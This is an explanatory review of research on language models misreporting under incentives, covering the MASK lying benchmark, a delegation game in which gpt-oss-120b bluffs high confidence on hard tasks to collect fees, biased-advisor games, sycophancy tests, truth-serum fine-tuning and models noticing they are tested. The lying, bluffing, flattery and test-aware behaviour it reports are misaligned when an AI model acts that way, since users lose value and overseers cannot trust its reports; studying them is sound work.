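Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark around this comparison. Each of its 1,528 examples concerns a claim with a known answer. A neutral question might be whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths, and a pressure prompt might be a request to reassure a customer who has paid to see one.

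The researchers ask the model the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program checks whether the statement under pressure contradicts the belief. In a sample of 150 examples, the automated verdicts agreed with human ones 86.4% of the time. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplies the fact, so the researchers don't need to ask for the belief.

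In the original tests of 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 45.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27.4%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often.

Newer models vary widely in how often they lie. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard gives the percentage of examples in which each model did not lie. Its top score is 96.28, barely higher than the 96.13 on Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.33, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 44.53. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Most still fit the pattern of larger models lying more, but two were much more honest than their size would suggest.

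A model can score high without usually telling the truth under pressure. About 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or come from a model with no stable belief, and the score counts these as not lying. A model that dodged every question would score 100. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this category also includes lies of omission.

Developers also use modified versions of the test, which makes their figures hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of lying fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, "possibly due to improved instruction-following". It also reports that better instruction-following made the model more willing to obey system prompts that encourage misuse. The drop in lying may therefore not reflect a general commitment to honesty.

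MASK is also a coarse test for forecasts, because it compares claims, not probabilities. If a model believes a claim with probability 0.6 and defends it as if the probability were 0.95, it has exaggerated considerably, but MASK would not count this as a lie.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows its chance of success, which is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. It reports either high or low confidence, and the user then delegates the task or does it herself.

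A completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, and delegating it incurs a fee of 0.10 whether or not the agent succeeds. She should delegate when the chance of success is above 0.60, so she wants to delegate only the easier tasks, while the agent has an incentive to be given all of them.

The game has two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or less able (20% are). She revises her opinion after each round, but she has to delegate to find out whether the agent would succeed.

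Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the user expected honesty, the agent would do better by misreporting. The user would assume that every report of high confidence came from an easy task. Even easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she would blame a failure on bad luck and trust the agent as much as before. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed.

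A user who expects bluffing can still find delegating worthwhile. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. If strategic agents always report high confidence, two-thirds of high reports come from easy tasks. The chance of success after a high report is then 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.62, which is just high enough for her to delegate.

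But one failure would now destroy the user's trust. An agent that bluffs on a hard task gets this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. If it admits the task is hard, it gives up this fee and keeps her trust for the next round. The agent does better by bluffing every time if it gives this round more than about 46% of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop completely, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck.

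Arghal and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b play the agent in the first round. They varied the user's opinion of the agent and the weight on each round, which produced 100 situations and about 4,000 reports. The prompt included the chance of success, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be.

The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, even though it had information indicating that it would probably fail the hard ones. Before choosing a report, it had to estimate the reward for each option. When the estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher estimated reward 95% of the time, so confusion doesn't seem to explain the false reports.

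The model bluffed less than the theoretical optimum. When the best strategy was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high report. A model that predicted the user better might bluff more.

The prompt encouraged bluffing by telling the model to maximize its payoff and assigning it the role of a "STRATEGIC" agent, whose signal need not match the truth. The 56% therefore measures how often a model bluffs when its instructions allow it, not how often it would bluff unprompted. The rate also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt.

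### Real tasks and the cost to users

The researchers also asked the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, both outside the game and within it, without telling it how likely it was to be right. The table compares 1,088 pairs of answers.

| Measure | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (difference between the two) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
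| Extra confidence in right answers over wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was at least 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but only 0.035 of the increase came from higher reports. The other 0.061 came from the model answering more questions incorrectly. The researchers couldn't explain this drop in accuracy. The reports also became less informative. In the game, 56% of them were exactly 1.0, so they often didn't distinguish answers the model was sure of from answers it doubted.

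To estimate the harm to users, Arghal and colleagues combined the bluffing rates from the first experiment with a simulated user. Doing a task herself is worth 0.50 to her. Delegating an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, a gain of 0.25, while delegating a hard one is worth 0.05, a loss of 0.45, so one bluff cancels the gain from nearly two easy tasks. Across all situations, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent.

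If she knew how often the agent bluffs, she could recover only about 29% of the loss, by refusing to delegate to agents whose high reports were too unreliable. The other 71% would remain because she still couldn't tell which high reports were false.

### Advisors with a known bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found much more informative reports in a different game. A sender sees a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver wants to match the state, while the sender wants the receiver to choose the state plus a fixed bias.

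Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.50. If the receiver believed the sender's messages, the sender would say 0.62. A receiver who knew this would subtract 0.12, so the sender would do better to say 0.74, and so on. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that, because of this, the sender's messages can only be vague in equilibrium. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

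The receiver responds to these messages with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants a response of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Senders below 0.26 prefer the lower response and those above it the higher one, so none of them gains by lying.

The researchers tested eight models over 39,569 calls, and the models mostly reported the state plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (no information about the state) to 1 (full information), the messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibria. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

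If the number is a claim about the state, these reports are misreports, because the number rises with the sender's bias while the state stays the same. They do little harm to a receiver who knows the bias and can subtract it. But the reports could equally be requests for the action the sender wants, which would not be dishonest.

The models' failure to be vague also doesn't show restraint. The simulated receiver had learned from earlier messages what each one usually meant, so it could correct for the constant exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's average squared loss was then typically about 0.016, compared with a theoretical 0.050 if it had used the two vague messages. Some models could be vague when the prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium had. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias.

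The two games differ mainly in whether the other player can correct for a misreport. In the Confidence Game, a bluff on a hard task looks identical to an honest report on an easy one, so the user can't correct for it, and bluffing often benefits the model. The Confidence Game's prompt also gave the model a strategic role and made it work out the payoff of each report. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do if vagueness were rewarded.

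### Flattery

A model can also change its report to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a model gives a company a 0.6 probability of meeting its sales target when the user expresses no opinion. If it reports 0.75 to an optimistic user and 0.45 to a pessimistic one, the difference may be due to sycophancy.

The user's opinion may also be evidence. If an optimistic user is the company's sales director, the model should probably raise its forecast, and this would be an honest change in credence. A shift toward the user's opinion is stronger evidence of flattery when the user has no special knowledge, or when the model already knows the answer.

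A model can improve on one test for flattery and barely change on another. xAI found that a user's misleading suggestion changed Grok 4.20's answer 4% of the time, down from 7% for Grok 4. But when xAI gave the model pairs of conversations in which users held opposite beliefs, its responses differed substantially in 35% of pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Developers can train a model to resist a user's opinion if they know the correct answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tried to do this without correct answers, using the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

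The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose respondents who believe "true" expect 70% of the group to agree with them, while those who believe "false" expect only 40% to say "true". If 70% do say "true", the group's average prediction is about 59%. (The method uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.) The answer "true" then earns

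ln(0.70/0.59) ≈ 0.17

and "false" earns about −0.21. A respondent who believes "true" expects it to be more common than the group predicts, and so expects to score better by saying it.

A second part of the score applies the logarithmic rule to the predictions, using the group's actual answers in place of an outcome. This gives respondents a reason to predict honestly. Neither part requires anyone to know whether the statement is true.

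Mytsyk and colleagues applied this to SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using true-or-false questions that came with a user's opinion. The model produced 64 responses to each question, and these served as the group of respondents. They proved that, under their assumptions about the model's beliefs, an answer that merely follows the user's opinion has a lower expected score than an honest one when the group is large enough.

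Before training, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions. After training, it changed the answer on 4%, and the model's accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. On the same questions, three of four other small models did not improve significantly. The fourth, Phi-3, improved significantly under only one of two prompts, and the researchers had to choose its saved version by hand.

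The theory also doesn't fully explain the success with SmolLM3. Rewarding only the predictions gives the model no direct incentive to answer differently, but it still reduced the changes by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. Each result comes from a single training run. A method that trained on the correct answers reduced the changes to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

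The score has weaknesses that matter for honesty. If the model stated the opposite of what it believed in every response, the group of responses would earn as much as if all were honest. A group that gives one answer unanimously, and predicts that it will, earns zero, which gives the model nothing to learn from. When the researchers removed the reward for predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. Users' opinions then rarely changed its answers, but the answers hardly depended on the questions either.

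### Other explanations for a shift

An incentive prompt can change the model's credence as well as its reason to misreport. If a prompt mentions that a client hopes for a high forecast, the model may infer that the client knows something. MASK tried to exclude prompts that claimed to offer new evidence. The Confidence Game's first experiment controls for this better by stating the probability, which leaves the model little to infer.

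For an ordinary forecast, researchers could tell the model that a coin toss decided whether the client profits from a high or a low number. The client's interest then says nothing about the event. Suppose the model reports 0.60 with no incentive, 0.80 when the client profits from a high number and 0.50 when the client profits from a low one. The two incentive reports average 0.65, so the rest of the prompt seems to have added 0.05, and the incentive moved the report by 0.15 in each direction. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

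Reports also vary by chance. Repeating the neutral question, as Zhou and colleagues did, shows how much they vary without any incentive. A long prompt may also make a task harder. Arghal and colleagues tested this by adding neutral text to the plain mathematics prompt. Accuracy did not fall, but the added text also repeated the answer format, so the test could not isolate the effect of length.

A model may also misunderstand the incentive. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked models outside the game about the two players' goals, the reasoning models answered 41 of 45 checks correctly, and the other models answered 39 of 60. When the researchers checked the text of the messages, they also found that their program had misread some answers. At one bias level, GPT-5.5 had stated the theoretical intervals almost perfectly, but the program had scored its messages as nearly uninformative.

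Role-play is harder to rule out. A model told to act as a salesperson may treat a false claim as part of the role. MASK avoids obvious fiction, but Scale Labs reports that 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, directly ask the model to contradict its belief. Ren and colleagues found that models often admitted afterwards that they had lied. These admissions are evidence that the models' beliefs had not changed, but a model that was playing a role could also admit to lying.

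A better control keeps the role and removes the benefit. In the Confidence Game, for example, researchers could keep calling the agent strategic but pay it the same fee whether or not the user delegates. If it still bluffed on 56% of hard tasks, the role would be a better explanation than the money. They could also keep the original fee but remove the role and the instruction to maximize payoff, to see whether the model still bluffs.

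Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested. It might then report honestly under every incentive, which would hide a habit of misreporting, or it might exaggerate because a test appears harmless. MASK avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" for this reason. Researchers can also set aside runs in which the model mentions a test, but this misses runs in which it detects the test without mentioning it. Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9% of xAI's separate safety audits, and xAI cautions that it may have been aware in others. A more convincing test would randomly vary the incentives in ordinary use, where there are fewer cues that an experiment is under way.
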